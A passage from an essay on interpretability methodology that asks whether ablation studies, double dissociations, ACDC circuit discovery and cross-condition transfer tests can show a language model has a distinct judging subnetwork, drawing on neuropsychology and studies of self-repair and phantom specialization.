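Clustering finds no modules because all eight weights have the same absolute value, so shuffling them leaves the graph unchanged. The masks find two modules because y₁ needs only the four weights on the paths from x₁ through h₁ and h₂ to y₁, and y₂ needs only the other four. Ablating h₁ damages both outputs, but ablating the direction in which h₁ and h₂ rise together removes y₁ and leaves y₂ intact.

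Circuit discovery can return a circuit from an input to an output that the input does not affect. Suppose a researcher uses ACDC to find the circuit for y₁. If the researcher corrupts only x₁, ACDC keeps the same four connections as the mask. If the researcher corrupts only x₂, ACDC should find no circuit, since y₁ does not depend on x₂. But the two contributions of x₂ to y₁ cancel, so replacing just one of them changes y₁. With a low threshold, ACDC therefore keeps the connections from x₂ to the hidden units and from the hidden units to y₁.

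The result of parameter decomposition depends on the data. If x₂ is often zero when x₁ is not, the parts that use x₂ are often inactive, so the method favors separating them from the parts that use x₁. If both are always nonzero, every part is needed on every input, and many other ways of splitting the matrices would be equally good.

A search over a language model's neurons or heads could likewise miss a judge whose verdict has its own subspace, as the tasks had in the tanh networks. Parameter decomposition might merge the judge with the answering machinery if every prompt in the data requires both. It would be more likely to separate them if some prompts required only an answer and others only a check.

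## Does damaging one ability and sparing another prove that there are two systems?

After a search finds a candidate judging subnetwork, the natural test is to damage it and see which abilities the network loses. Neuropsychologists have long inferred the structure of the mind from the effects of brain damage in this way. Their critics tried the same reasoning on artificial networks and electronic circuits, where they could check the conclusion against the actual structure.

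### From two patients to two systems

The argument for two systems starts from patients with opposite deficits. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) gives an example from reading. Patient KT could read all the regular words and made-up words in a test but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint", which break the usual rules of pronunciation. Patient WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Some psychologists concluded that readers have one system that looks up whole words and another that applies rules. On this account, KT's damage affected the look-up system and WB's affected the rule system.

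KT alone would not have been enough, because one task may be harder than another. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), recounts an example from the psychologist Karl Lashley's studies of rats with damage to the cortex. Losing more than 15% of the cortex, from any part of it, seriously impaired a rat's ability to run a complex maze, but rats kept the habit of running a simpler maze after losing as much as 50%. A rat missing 30% would therefore do badly in the complex maze and well in the simple one. This doesn't mean that each maze has its own brain region, because the complex maze just needs more of the same cortex.

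If one task is harder than another, that can explain why damage impairs the first and spares the second, but it cannot also explain the reverse pattern. Chater and Ganis (1991) point out in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes* that many people can walk but not run, but presumably nobody can run but not walk. In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber therefore asked for a second patient, with damage in a different place and the opposite deficit. He called the combined result a double dissociation and wrote that "conclusive proof" of specialisation required one. Davies argues that a double dissociation supports an inference to the best explanation and is not a proof. Two systems would explain the two patients, so the strength of the argument depends on how well other explanations account for them.

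### A network without a part for abstract words

In another pair of patients, PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones, while CAV could read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. Teuber's reasoning would suggest separate systems for the two kinds of word. A well-known rival explanation comes from a network that Plaut and Shallice built in *Deep dyslexia* (1993), which pronounces written words by way of their meanings. *Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) examines the network's double dissociation.

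Plaut and Shallice trained the network on 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, in pairs that differ by one letter, such as "rope" and "role". They represented each meaning as a pattern over 98 features, such as "has legs" or "relates to money". Concrete words averaged 18.2 features and abstract words 4.7, on the theory that people can say more about concrete things than about abstract ones.

The letters of a word activate ten intermediate units, which activate the features. Ten clean-up units exchange signals with the features, so a roughly correct set of features settles into the exact one over several cycles. The second half of the network then turns the features into sounds.

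In each experiment, Plaut and Shallice deleted a random share of one set of connections and counted the words the network still pronounced correctly. The table gives averages over 50 such deletions.

| Connections damaged | Share deleted | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to intermediate units | 20% | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| Letters to intermediate units | 25% | 44.2% | 21.3% |
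| Features to clean-up units | 20% | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| Features to clean-up units | 50% | 43.5% | 56.4% |
| Features to clean-up units | 70% | 28.4% | 42.7% |

Damage near the letters hurt abstract words more, while heavy damage to the clean-up connections hurt concrete words more. Plaut and Shallice explain both results by how many features a word has. The many features of a concrete word drive most clean-up units close to 0 or 1, so the clean-up loop can repair a faulty pattern. An abstract word has fewer features and leaves the units nearer 0.5, so the loop helps it less. Its pronunciation therefore depends more on an accurate signal from the letters but suffers less when the loop fails.

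Both kinds of word still use the whole network. All 40 words pass through the same ten intermediate units, and deleting a fifth of the connections to the clean-up units cost both kinds about 21 percentage points. No set of connections serves only abstract words. (One prediction failed. Plaut and Shallice had expected abstract words to be closer to their final meanings before clean-up, and found that concrete words were closer.)

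The effects of individual lesions vary a lot around these averages. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, report that in Plaut's 1995 simulations, random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit. They built a simpler network in which letters connect directly to features and features connect to each other. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and deleted between 10% and 80% of the connections from letters to features. Most of the copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. A researcher who picked one copy of each kind would have a double dissociation from damage to a single set of connections.

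Malharin and colleagues used a lenient criterion, since they counted any copy with a larger error on concrete words, however small the difference. When they damaged the connections among the features, performance fell disproportionately only on concrete words, so processing was divided to some extent even in this simple network.

### Network size and confounded tasks

In 1995, Bullinaria and Nick Chater had argued instead, from their own simulations, that a small network can show a double dissociation because its individual units act as modules. They argued that the effect disappears in larger networks that spread the work over many units.

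Take an output unit that adds up contributions from three hidden units, the units between input and output. If the contributions are 5, −4 and 1, the sum is 2. Removing the first hidden unit changes the sum to −3 and reverses the output. If the same total of 2 comes from a hundred contributions of 0.02 each, removing one hardly matters. Bullinaria measures this with the ratio of one contribution to the total:

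C = cⱼ / Σₖ cₖ

In the example, the ratio is 2.5 for the hidden unit that contributes 5 and 0.01 for each of the hundred. In Bullinaria's simulations, many ratios were well above 1 in networks with 30 hidden units, but very few were in networks with 100. He concludes that a network may need tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units to avoid such accidents. One can estimate the same ratio for the heads and MLP blocks of a transformer, since their outputs are also summed.

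In the larger networks, Bullinaria and Chater found only single dissociations. Their networks learned regular items, which all follow one rule, and irregular items, which don't. Damage destroyed performance on the irregular items first. During training, the weight changes for regular items reinforce each other, while those for irregular items partly cancel. The output for a regular item is therefore further from the cutoff between right and wrong, so it takes more damage to push it across.

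Items that occur often in training also end up further from the cutoff, which can reverse the result. In 1993 Virginia Marchman reported a network in which damage affected regular verbs more than irregular ones. Bullinaria points out that she presented the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as the regular ones. He reproduced the reversal in a network with 100 hidden units by making its irregular items 20 times as frequent.

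Bullinaria also found an exception to the conclusion he had reached with Chater. When irregular items were about 30 times as frequent as regular ones, light damage mostly destroyed regular items and heavy damage mostly destroyed irregular ones. He obtained a full double dissociation in a distributed network by comparing the removal of units with the removal of connections, each at a suitable level of damage. This required a careful balance between two properties of the items and two kinds of damage. Bullinaria notes that languages may reach a similar balance on their own, because irregular words tend to die out or become regular unless people use them often.

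Bullinaria thinks Plaut's result doesn't depend on small size or unequal frequencies. On this view, the two sites contribute to the two kinds of word in different proportions, and the only dispute is whether to call the sites modules. Neither site is a module in the sense used here. The 70% lesion of the clean-up connections hurt concrete words most, but the network also failed on more than half of the abstract words. The double dissociation index of Saha and colleagues would be only about 0.14 for that lesion and the 20% lesion near the letters.

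### What a single resource can produce

Some double dissociations could arise from damage to a single resource that both tasks need. Suppose one lesion leaves scores of 0.9 on task X and 0.7 on task Y, and another leaves 0.2 on X and 0.4 on Y. The network does better on X than on Y after the first lesion, and better on Y than on X after the second. But both scores are higher after the first lesion, so it may just have destroyed less of the shared resource. Task X might need a lot of that resource before it works at all, while Y improves gradually as more becomes available. Bullinaria calls such cases resource artefacts.

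State-trace analysis separates these cases from ones that a single resource cannot explain. Donald Bamber introduced it in 1979, and John Dunn and Kim Kirsner developed a related test for dissociations in 1988. The researcher plots scores on one task against scores on the other, with one point per lesion. If both scores depend only on a single resource, and more of it never makes either task worse, all the points must lie on one rising curve.

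Suppose one lesion gives the pair (0.9, 0.4) and another gives (0.5, 0.8). Since 0.9 is greater than 0.5, the first lesion must have left more of the resource. The score on Y should then be at least as high after the first lesion as after the second, but it is 0.4 instead of 0.8. So no single resource of this kind can produce both pairs.

The test uses only the order of the scores, so a point of accuracy need not mean the same thing on both tasks. This helps with language models, where guessing gives 50% accuracy on yes-or-no questions about a sum but almost 0% when the model has to produce the sum. The scores must still be precise enough to establish their order. With 100 test questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a difference of 40 points is large enough to rely on, but a difference of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

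Plaut and Shallice's network fails the test for a single resource. Concrete words did better after a 20% lesion near the letters (52.7% correct, against 25.4% for abstract words), but abstract words did better after a 70% lesion of the clean-up connections (42.7%, against 28.4% for concrete words). Within each site, however, heavier damage lowered both scores together, so plotting one score against the other gives a separate rising curve for each site.

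The argument fails if a change can help one task while harming the other, as moving a yes-or-no cutoff does. Suppose a model computes one validity score, and the scores of valid and invalid conclusions form two bell curves one standard deviation apart. With a low cutoff, the model accepts 90% of valid conclusions and rejects 39% of invalid ones. With a higher cutoff, it accepts 50% and rejects 84%. These results nearly match the pairs (0.9, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.8), but the model has only one score, like network A, and the two lesions have only shifted it relative to the cutoff. An ablation that seems to remove the ability to reject invalid conclusions may only have caused such a shift. Measuring the AUC would reveal this, because it stays at about 0.76 wherever the cutoff is.

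Dunn and Kirsner's reversed association test covers this possibility by requiring at least three points. If the undamaged network scores (0.95, 0.95), moving from (0.5, 0.8) to that point raises both scores, while moving from (0.5, 0.8) to (0.9, 0.4) raises the first and lowers the second. No curve that only rises or only falls passes through all three points, so at least two things must have varied between the conditions.

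### Two dimensions without two modules

Two abilities can be impaired separately without damage to two different parts of a network. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained a network to form the past tense of English verbs. Without interference, it learned regular and irregular verbs perfectly. In one condition, they removed 80% of its connections before training, and it then got 75% of regular verbs and 22% of irregular ones correct. In another, they left the connections intact but hid the regular ending in 60% of the training examples, as if the learner had failed to hear it. This network got 38% of regular verbs and 97% of irregular ones correct.

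A single resource cannot explain the pairs (75, 22) and (38, 97), but the two quantities that varied were the number of connections and the quality of the training examples, and neither is a module for a kind of verb. McClelland and Lupyan interfered before or during training, so their result applies most directly to differences between separately trained models. Plaut's lesions show that damaging a finished network raises the same problem.

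A double dissociation can mislead even when a system has modules. Chater and Ganis showed this with a small memory circuit of the kind found in digital computers. The circuit receives a stream of letters, each "a" or "b". In repetition mode it outputs each letter as it arrives, and in rehearsal mode it keeps outputting one letter and ignores the rest. Of the lesions they tried, 5 destroyed only repetition, 9 destroyed only rehearsal and 16 destroyed both. These results wrongly suggest that the circuit has one module for repetition and one for rehearsal.

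Both tasks use both halves of the circuit, so it has no such modules. One half controls whether new input gets through, and the other stores a letter. The lesions that destroyed only repetition left a circuit that could switch from "a" to "b" but not back. It could still hold a single letter, but it could not repeat a changing sequence. So a fault in shared machinery can affect only one task if the other never needs the failed operation.

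Chater and Ganis trace the mistake to the assumption that a single number can describe how damaged a module is. A logic gate can fail by always outputting 0, by always outputting 1, or by passing on just one of its inputs, and these faults affect the two tasks differently even if they are equally severe. The same concern applies to ablating an attention head, because setting its output to zero and setting it to the average are different kinds of damage, and the choice between them can change which task suffers more.

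In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording did a similar experiment on a simulated 6502, a microprocessor used in early home computers and games consoles. They removed its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Most removals stopped all three games or none, but some stopped only one. The transistors carry out general operations such as addition, and a game fails if it needs the operation that the removal damaged. The logic of double dissociation would wrongly imply that the chip has a *Donkey Kong* part and a *Space Invaders* part. The chip's design does not follow the experimenters' division into games, and "judging" and "answering" may likewise be the wrong categories for the parts of a language model.

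Ablation can also miss part of what a component does. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, trained small networks on logic problems and ablated each hidden unit in turn. In one network, removing a particular unit caused errors only on "if ... then" problems, but in the intact network that unit responded to both "if ... then" and "not both ... and". They also found evidence for the traditional inference, since removing units with no recognisable role caused little or no damage, and removing units with a specific role caused specific deficits. The networks had 9 or 16 hidden units, so by Bullinaria's standard they were small enough for single units to act as modules.

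Two abilities can also dissociate sharply when they share most of their mechanism and only small parts are separate. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), Chater gives the example of one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts and another with the reverse allergy. The same digestive system handles both foods, apart from a few chemical steps. Similarly, in a language model, the heads that turn a verdict into the word "invalid" might be separate from those that write out the sum, even if everything before them is shared.

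### What an ablation study should report

A hypothetical model solves 95% of a set of sums and, when shown worked sums, correctly labels 95% of them as right or wrong. After a researcher removes ten attention heads, it labels 65% correctly and still solves 90%. This is a single dissociation. The removed heads may be a separate judge for sums, or labelling may just be more fragile than solving. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher also needs to find a set of heads whose removal harms solving and largely spares labelling.

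Tasks with equal starting accuracy can still differ in difficulty. The model might solve sums with a wide margin between the right answer and its nearest rival but label them with a narrow one, so any damage would affect labelling first. Bullinaria's regular and irregular items differed in this way. One check is to add increasing amounts of random noise to all the activations and choose sums for which both abilities decline at the same rate. Another is to vary the size of each lesion and compare lesions that do equal damage to one task, which is more informative than comparing two arbitrary lesions. In Plaut and Shallice's table, the 25% letter lesion and the 50% clean-up lesion both leave about 44% of concrete words correct, but the letter lesion leaves 21% of abstract words correct and the clean-up lesion leaves 56%. For the labelling task, the researcher should report the AUC as well as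 accuracy, in case the ablation has only moved the cutoff.

Teuber suspected that a brain lesion has a specific effect that depends on its location and a general effect that may depend on its size. To separate these effects in a network, the researcher can remove ten random heads from the same layers and measure how much each ability suffers. Some heads write much larger vectors to the residual stream than others, so a better control matches the total size of the removed outputs as well as the number of heads.

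A handful of random sets is too few, because unusual lesions turn up by chance. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and argue that these were the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose 1,000 random lesions affect two tasks equally on average, and the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 10 points. About 23 lesions will then favour each task by more than 20 points. A paper that reported only one lesion from each tail would appear to show a strong double dissociation, but it would not be evidence of two systems.

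The researcher should therefore publish the whole distribution and show where the chosen heads fall in it. In the example, removing them lowered the labelling score by 25 points more than the solving score. That gap would be remarkable if no random set had produced one above 10 points, but not if dozens had matched it. A search that selects heads for their large effect will also select some whose effect was large by chance, so the effect must also appear on sums the search did not use. A small effect is harder to interpret, because other heads may compensate for the missing ones and hide the damage.

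## When do two different-looking circuits perform the same computation?

A network can have several routes to the same output. If a researcher removes one, another may take over and hide the effect of the removal. An automated search may also return different circuits on different runs because it finds different routes. A researcher could mistake either result for evidence of a second judging subnetwork.

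### Backup components

Wang and colleagues found that when they ablated the heads that copy the name to the output in GPT-2 small's "Mary and John" circuit, later heads started to copy it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for this behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's answer. They also measured its total effect, which is how far that logit moves when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers respond.

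For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation also deprives later layers of something they may need. But later layers compensated. After an ablation of attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 added more to the answer's logit than before. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. Some late MLP blocks that pushed the leading answer's logit down in the intact model also pushed it down less after the ablation. At the middle layers, where both responses were strongest, together they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

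Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several model families. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and an ablation study would measure less than half of the head's contribution. The amount of repair varied widely from token to token, so no fixed correction can remove this bias. On some tokens, the model did better without the head.

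Part of this repair happens without a spare component. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the last vector by a measure of that vector's length. Removing a head tends to shorten the vector, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this explains up to 30% of the repair. Some of the rest comes from components that partly cancel earlier ones. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though no other component has taken over the head's work.

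Such cancellation also happens in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, these vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 is exactly opposite and 0 is unrelated). Layers further apart showed no such opposition. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. They interpret this as later layers rejecting unsuitable features that earlier layers propose, but a fixed rule that subtracts part of whatever arrives along certain directions could produce much the same measurements without judging any feature right or wrong.

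A true backup does the same job as the component it replaces, so it is not a second judge either. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads in the "Mary and John" circuit also copy names on ordinary text, with no ablation. In the original task, the backups also started copying when they received the residual stream that the main heads read. The backups seem to respond to the same signal as the main heads, which usually remove it first.

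Suppose two heads can both mark a sum as invalid, but the later one does so only if the earlier one has not. Ablating the earlier head would then hardly change the model's labels, but this would not show that the head is unimportant or that the later head is an independent judge. Researchers can test whether the later head is a backup by ablating each head alone and comparing the labels sum by sum. A backup would flag the same sums as the head it replaces, while a judge with its own standard would flag some different ones. Ablating both heads together would show how much the model depends on the check they share.

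### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Redundancy also affects circuit discovery, because ACDC may keep only one of two equivalent routes, and a small change in the inputs can determine which. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested how misleading the results can be by changing the inputs while keeping the task the same. They used five Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights and have public training text.

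Each prompt consists of five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model has to output the target because it followed the same five words earlier. In the corrupted version, the researchers replaced the repeated words with random ones, so the model had no pattern to continue.

They sorted words by their frequency in Pythia's training text and drew all the words in a prompt from one of four bands (low, medium, high or very high). A fifth condition, the control, drew words from all four bands, weighted by frequency. All words were lower-case single tokens, and the four bands had the same mix of word lengths. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five models in each of the five conditions, with fresh prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits.

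The four larger models got at least 92.9% of the prompts right in every band, and each of their circuits recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Removing a circuit's edges from the network reduced accuracy to zero or almost zero. The 70-million-weight model was only 30 to 67% accurate, so its circuits are less informative.

The circuits seem at first to specialise by word frequency. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were larger. In the largest model, circuits for the low-frequency band used 3.2% of all edges, compared with 2.5% for the very-high-frequency band. Circuits from the same band also shared more edges than circuits from different bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured this overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 score 50/150, or 0.33.

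| Model | Overlap, two runs on the same band | Overlap, different bands |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

The differences between the columns are statistically reliable but tiny. On the largest model, two ACDC runs on words from the same frequency band overlap by only 0.385, while a run on rare words and a run on common words overlap by about 0.37. Someone who made only the second comparison might report two mechanisms, but almost all of the apparent difference would come from the search. Studies of judging subnetworks need the same baseline, because a low overlap between a circuit for solving sums and a circuit for checking them means little until the researcher has extracted each circuit several times.

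### How to read a transfer matrix

A better test is whether one circuit can perform the other's task. In a cross-condition transfer test, a researcher runs each circuit on the inputs of every condition and puts the accuracies in a matrix. In an invented example, a model labels sums written in digits or words as right or wrong, and a researcher extracts one circuit for each format. Guessing would score 50%.

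If the model has a single mechanism, the matrix might look like this:

| Circuit extracted from | Tested on digits | Tested on words |
|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 93% | 86% |
| Sums in words | 91% | 88% |

If it has two mechanisms, the matrix might look like this:

| Circuit extracted from | Tested on digits | Tested on words |
|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 93% | 54% |
| Sums in words | 52% | 88% |

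Numbers within a column can be compared directly because they come from the same test inputs. In the single-mechanism matrix, the circuits differ by only 2 points in each column. In the two-mechanism matrix, they differ by 41 points on digits and 34 on words. Both circuits in the single-mechanism matrix do worse on sums in words than on sums in digits, so the digit circuit's fall from 93% to 86% comes from the sums being harder, not from specialisation.

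High transfer is weak evidence if the circuits are large. The whole network would transfer perfectly to every condition, even if it contained two separate judging subnetworks. A large circuit can also include a small one, in which case the large circuit works on the small one's inputs, but the small circuit doesn't work on the large one's. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' study, the circuits of the largest model contained less than 3% of its edges on average, and each of the 75 circuits outperformed 100 random sets of edges of the same size.

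Failed transfer shows that the two circuits rely on different parts, but those parts may still perform the same operation, as the two adders in Csordás and colleagues' networks did. To show that two checks on sums apply different standards, a researcher would need to find a case where one check accepts a sum and the other rejects an equivalent sum.

### Phantom specialization

The Pythia circuits mostly transferred between bands. In the 160M, 410M and 1B models, circuits from the two lower bands scored 92 to 97% on the two higher bands, and circuits from the higher bands scored 83 to 92% on the lower ones. The asymmetry was stronger in the largest model, at 92% in one direction and 72% in the other. This fits the difference in circuit size, because the larger circuits for rare words contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words.

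To find out what the differing edges do, Bayat Makou and colleagues counted how many of the five conditions each edge appeared in. The edges found in all five form a universal core, which alone keeps 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. The researchers then added each band's own edges to the core and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others.

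| Model | Gain on the same band (points) | Mean gain on other bands (points) | Gain from random edges (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 12.2 | 9.9 | 1.4 |
| 160M | 30.4 | 28.2 | 2.8 |
| 410M | 45.0 | 43.4 | 2.4 |
| 1B | 51.3 | 48.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.4B | 75.6 | 73.3 | 1.0 |

Transfer efficiency is the ratio of the gain on other bands to the gain on the same band. It would be 1 if the edges helped all bands equally and near 0 if they helped only the band they were found for. It rose from 0.81 in the smallest model to 0.97 in the largest, so edges found for rare words helped almost as much with common words.

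Bayat Makou and colleagues define the added edges as those unique to one band, but in every model the gains match the whole gap between the core and the full circuit. The test may therefore have added everything outside the core, including edges that several bands share, which would make transfer easier. Their result for a broader core, made up of edges found in at least three of the five conditions, avoids this problem. That core closed at least 99% of the gap in all models above 70M, so the circuits could do without the edges unique to a band.

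Redundancy explains why the broader core works so much better than the universal one. If two routes are equivalent and ACDC selects one in four conditions and the other in the fifth, the universal core includes neither, but the broader core includes the one selected in four conditions. Edges unique to one band were also unstable. Only 1 to 2% of them appeared in all three runs, compared with 57 to 82% of the edges in the universal core.

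The researchers use the term "phantom specialization" for circuits that differ in structure when tests on every condition give no reliable evidence that they compute different things. The universal core appears to contain the known mechanism in which an early and a later attention head together continue a repeated sequence. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the later head's attention pattern belonged to the core.

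Swapping internal states between bands gave a similar result. The researchers took the residual stream at the last position of a prompt in one band, inserted it into a run on a prompt from another band, and checked whether the model then output the first prompt's target. In models above 70M it did so at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band were no more than 0.4 percentage points better. Swaps in the first three layers never had this effect. But the most effective layer was always late, such as layer 21 of 24 in the largest model. By that point the stream may already contain the target word, so the swap could also work between circuits that reach the same word by different routes. The transfer tests are better evidence about the route.

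Circuits still had a slight advantage on their own band, ranging from 1.6 to 2.8 points in the table and statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to their ablation method, which gives unselected edges their values from the corrupted prompt, because the advantage disappears when they set those edges to zero. That explanation works best for the 160M model, where the added edges still raised accuracy by 12.7 points on both the same band and the others. In the three largest models, zero ablation damaged the network so badly that the added edges helped by less than half a point, too little for a difference to show. When the researchers used average values instead, the advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points, larger than before but not statistically significant. Weak specialisation is therefore still possible.

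### Edges or whole components

A researcher testing a circuit must decide which edges to keep. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges the search selected. Source-level evaluation, which Bayat Makou and colleagues describe as the usual practice, keeps all outgoing edges of every component with at least one edge in the circuit.

Suppose a head sends its output along edges to 40 later components, and the circuit includes two of those edges. A source-level test also leaves the other 38 intact. If the network can produce the answer through some of them, the circuit scores well even though its own edges are not enough to produce it. In the 1.4-billion-weight model, the universal core was about 12% accurate at edge level and about 97% at source level, an increase of 85 points. In the smallest model, the increase was 22 points.

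Source-level tests can also miss a real difference. If two circuits use the same heads but different outgoing connections, they become identical once the researcher restores all of those heads' connections, so they always transfer perfectly. If the same heads sent one signal to the parts that produce an answer and another to the parts that judge it, only an edge-level test could separate the two circuits.

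### A task with two mechanisms

Finding no difference means little unless the method can find one where it exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small four-layer transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt tells the network which rule to follow. Under one cue, it must find an earlier occurrence of a given token and output the token that came next. Under the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the answer in a fixed table memorised during training. Two prompts can therefore differ only in the cue and have different right answers.

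Seven of the networks learned both rules, and six of these passed a test for double dissociation that the researchers ran before searching for circuits. To pass, a network had to get worse at copying but still give the memorised answers when the attention heads in its last three layers were ablated, and show the opposite pattern when the MLP blocks in those layers were ablated.

The circuit search gave a very different result from the one on word frequency. Repeated circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. Circuits were 99.9% accurate under their own cue and 57.7% accurate under the other, where guessing between the two candidate answers would score 50%. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other, with an average transfer efficiency of −0.06.

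This control shows that the method can detect two mechanisms when one relies on attention heads and the other on MLP blocks. A judge inside a language model might share most of its heads with the machinery that produces answers, and the control does not show that the method would detect such a judge.

The original experiment could also have missed some differences. The smallest own-band advantage it had an 80% chance of detecting was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. ACDC also kept or deleted each edge at all token positions at once. If rare words used an edge at one position and common words used it at another, the edge would appear in both circuits and the circuits would transfer. The researchers also didn't look for separate features inside a component. A head can send two signals along one edge in different directions of activation space, just as Saha and colleagues'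 tanh networks held separable tasks in the same units.

In a second task, the five models had to choose between "is" and "are" when a noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb. Circuits from different frequency bands again transferred well, with efficiencies of 0.94 to 0.99, and only the 410M model showed a statistically significant advantage (1.9 points) for circuits tested on their own band. But rare words no longer produced consistently larger circuits, and in four of the five models, circuits now transferred better from common words to rare ones than the other way around. The size difference and the direction of the asymmetry therefore seem specific to the copying task.

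### Different mechanisms for similar behaviour

Some networks develop distinct mechanisms for what looks like one ability. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt without any change to the weights. They trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences from Markov chains, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. They trained each network on sequences from a fixed set of chains and varied the number of chains between networks.

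A network can solve this task by generalising, which means estimating the probabilities from the sequence it is given. It can also memorise the chains, identify which one produced the sequence, and use that chain's probabilities. Either strategy can use the frequencies of single states or of neighbouring pairs. After A B A B A, for example, single-state frequencies favour A as the next state because A makes up three of the five states, while pair frequencies favour B because B has followed A every time.

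Gibson and colleagues found all four combinations, each with its own circuit. They traced the circuits by replacing the value on one edge at a time with its average and measuring how the prediction changed.

| Strategy | Single-state frequencies | Pair frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Generalise | The first attention layer averages over the sequence, and an MLP block turns the average into a prediction | The first attention layer records each state's predecessor, and the second finds what followed earlier occurrences of the current state |
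| Memorise | MLP blocks combine the average with the current state to recall a chain's probabilities | The network pools the pairs into a summary of the chain, which later processing uses to recall its probabilities |

All networks began by generalising from single states. They moved on to memorising when the collection had few chains, and switched abruptly to generalising from pairs when it had many. With an intermediate number of chains, they generalised from pairs for a while and then gradually started to memorise.

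Networks that memorise do poorly on chains outside their collection, while networks that generalise from pairs succeed, so the circuits compute different functions. This conclusion does not depend on differences between the circuits' edges. But the four circuits mostly come from different networks or different stages of training, so they do not show that a finished network contains two mechanisms that could give conflicting answers about the same input.

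The same study suggests that two mechanisms can also give the same answers, so matching outputs do not prove that there is only one mechanism. In a simplified model with suitable layer sizes, the kind of circuit that memorises pairs could generalise to new chains too. A network could then make the best possible predictions with either this circuit or the one that looks up earlier occurrences.

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, argue that this happens when a language model gets stuck repeating a passage. They gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary sentences and had it choose the most likely token at every step. It fell into a loop in 82% of cases. For each loop, they made a second prompt that contained the repeated passage twice, and the model continued that prompt with the same passage. They could then compare two runs with identical outputs.

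The model's confidence was high from the start when the loop followed ordinary text, but began low and rose steeply after prompts that already contained the repetition. The researchers also translated each attention head's output into token scores to see whether it pushed towards continuing the loop. One head in layer 8 did so after ordinary text but pushed against it after the repeated prompts, while a head in layer 10 pushed strongly towards it only after the repeated prompts. Two other heads contributed in both cases. After ordinary text, their contribution peaked only after two cycles of the loop, so an ordinary loop may eventually trigger the same copying mechanism as the repeated prompts.

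Mahaut and Franzon also let the model sample from several likely tokens. When the input already contained several repetitions, loops that had begun after ordinary text tended to continue with different wording, while the other loops stayed close to the original passage. This is not fully independent evidence for two mechanisms, because the effect of sampling depends on how confident the model is in each token.

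Bayat Makou and colleagues cite these results as an example of genuine specialisation, but Mahaut and Franzon did not ablate the heads or test whether a circuit for one kind of loop works on the other. Different heads may be active because the prompts differ, even if both kinds of loop depend on the same mechanism. A transfer test on Pythia-1.4B, which both teams studied, could help settle this. The case for two mechanisms would be much weaker if a circuit extracted from loops after ordinary text also sustained the loops after repeated prompts, and vice versa.

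## Can a redescription pass a causal test?

Transfer tests compare circuits with each other. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed since 2021, compares a network with an algorithm it might be running. A researcher proposes an algorithm, such as "work out an answer, check it, and withhold it if the check fails", and tests whether the network's internal states behave like the algorithm's variables. This is a stricter test than a probe, because the algorithm must predict how the output changes when someone intervenes on the network. But an algorithm can pass without describing a mechanism that the network uses.

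### Matching a network to an algorithm

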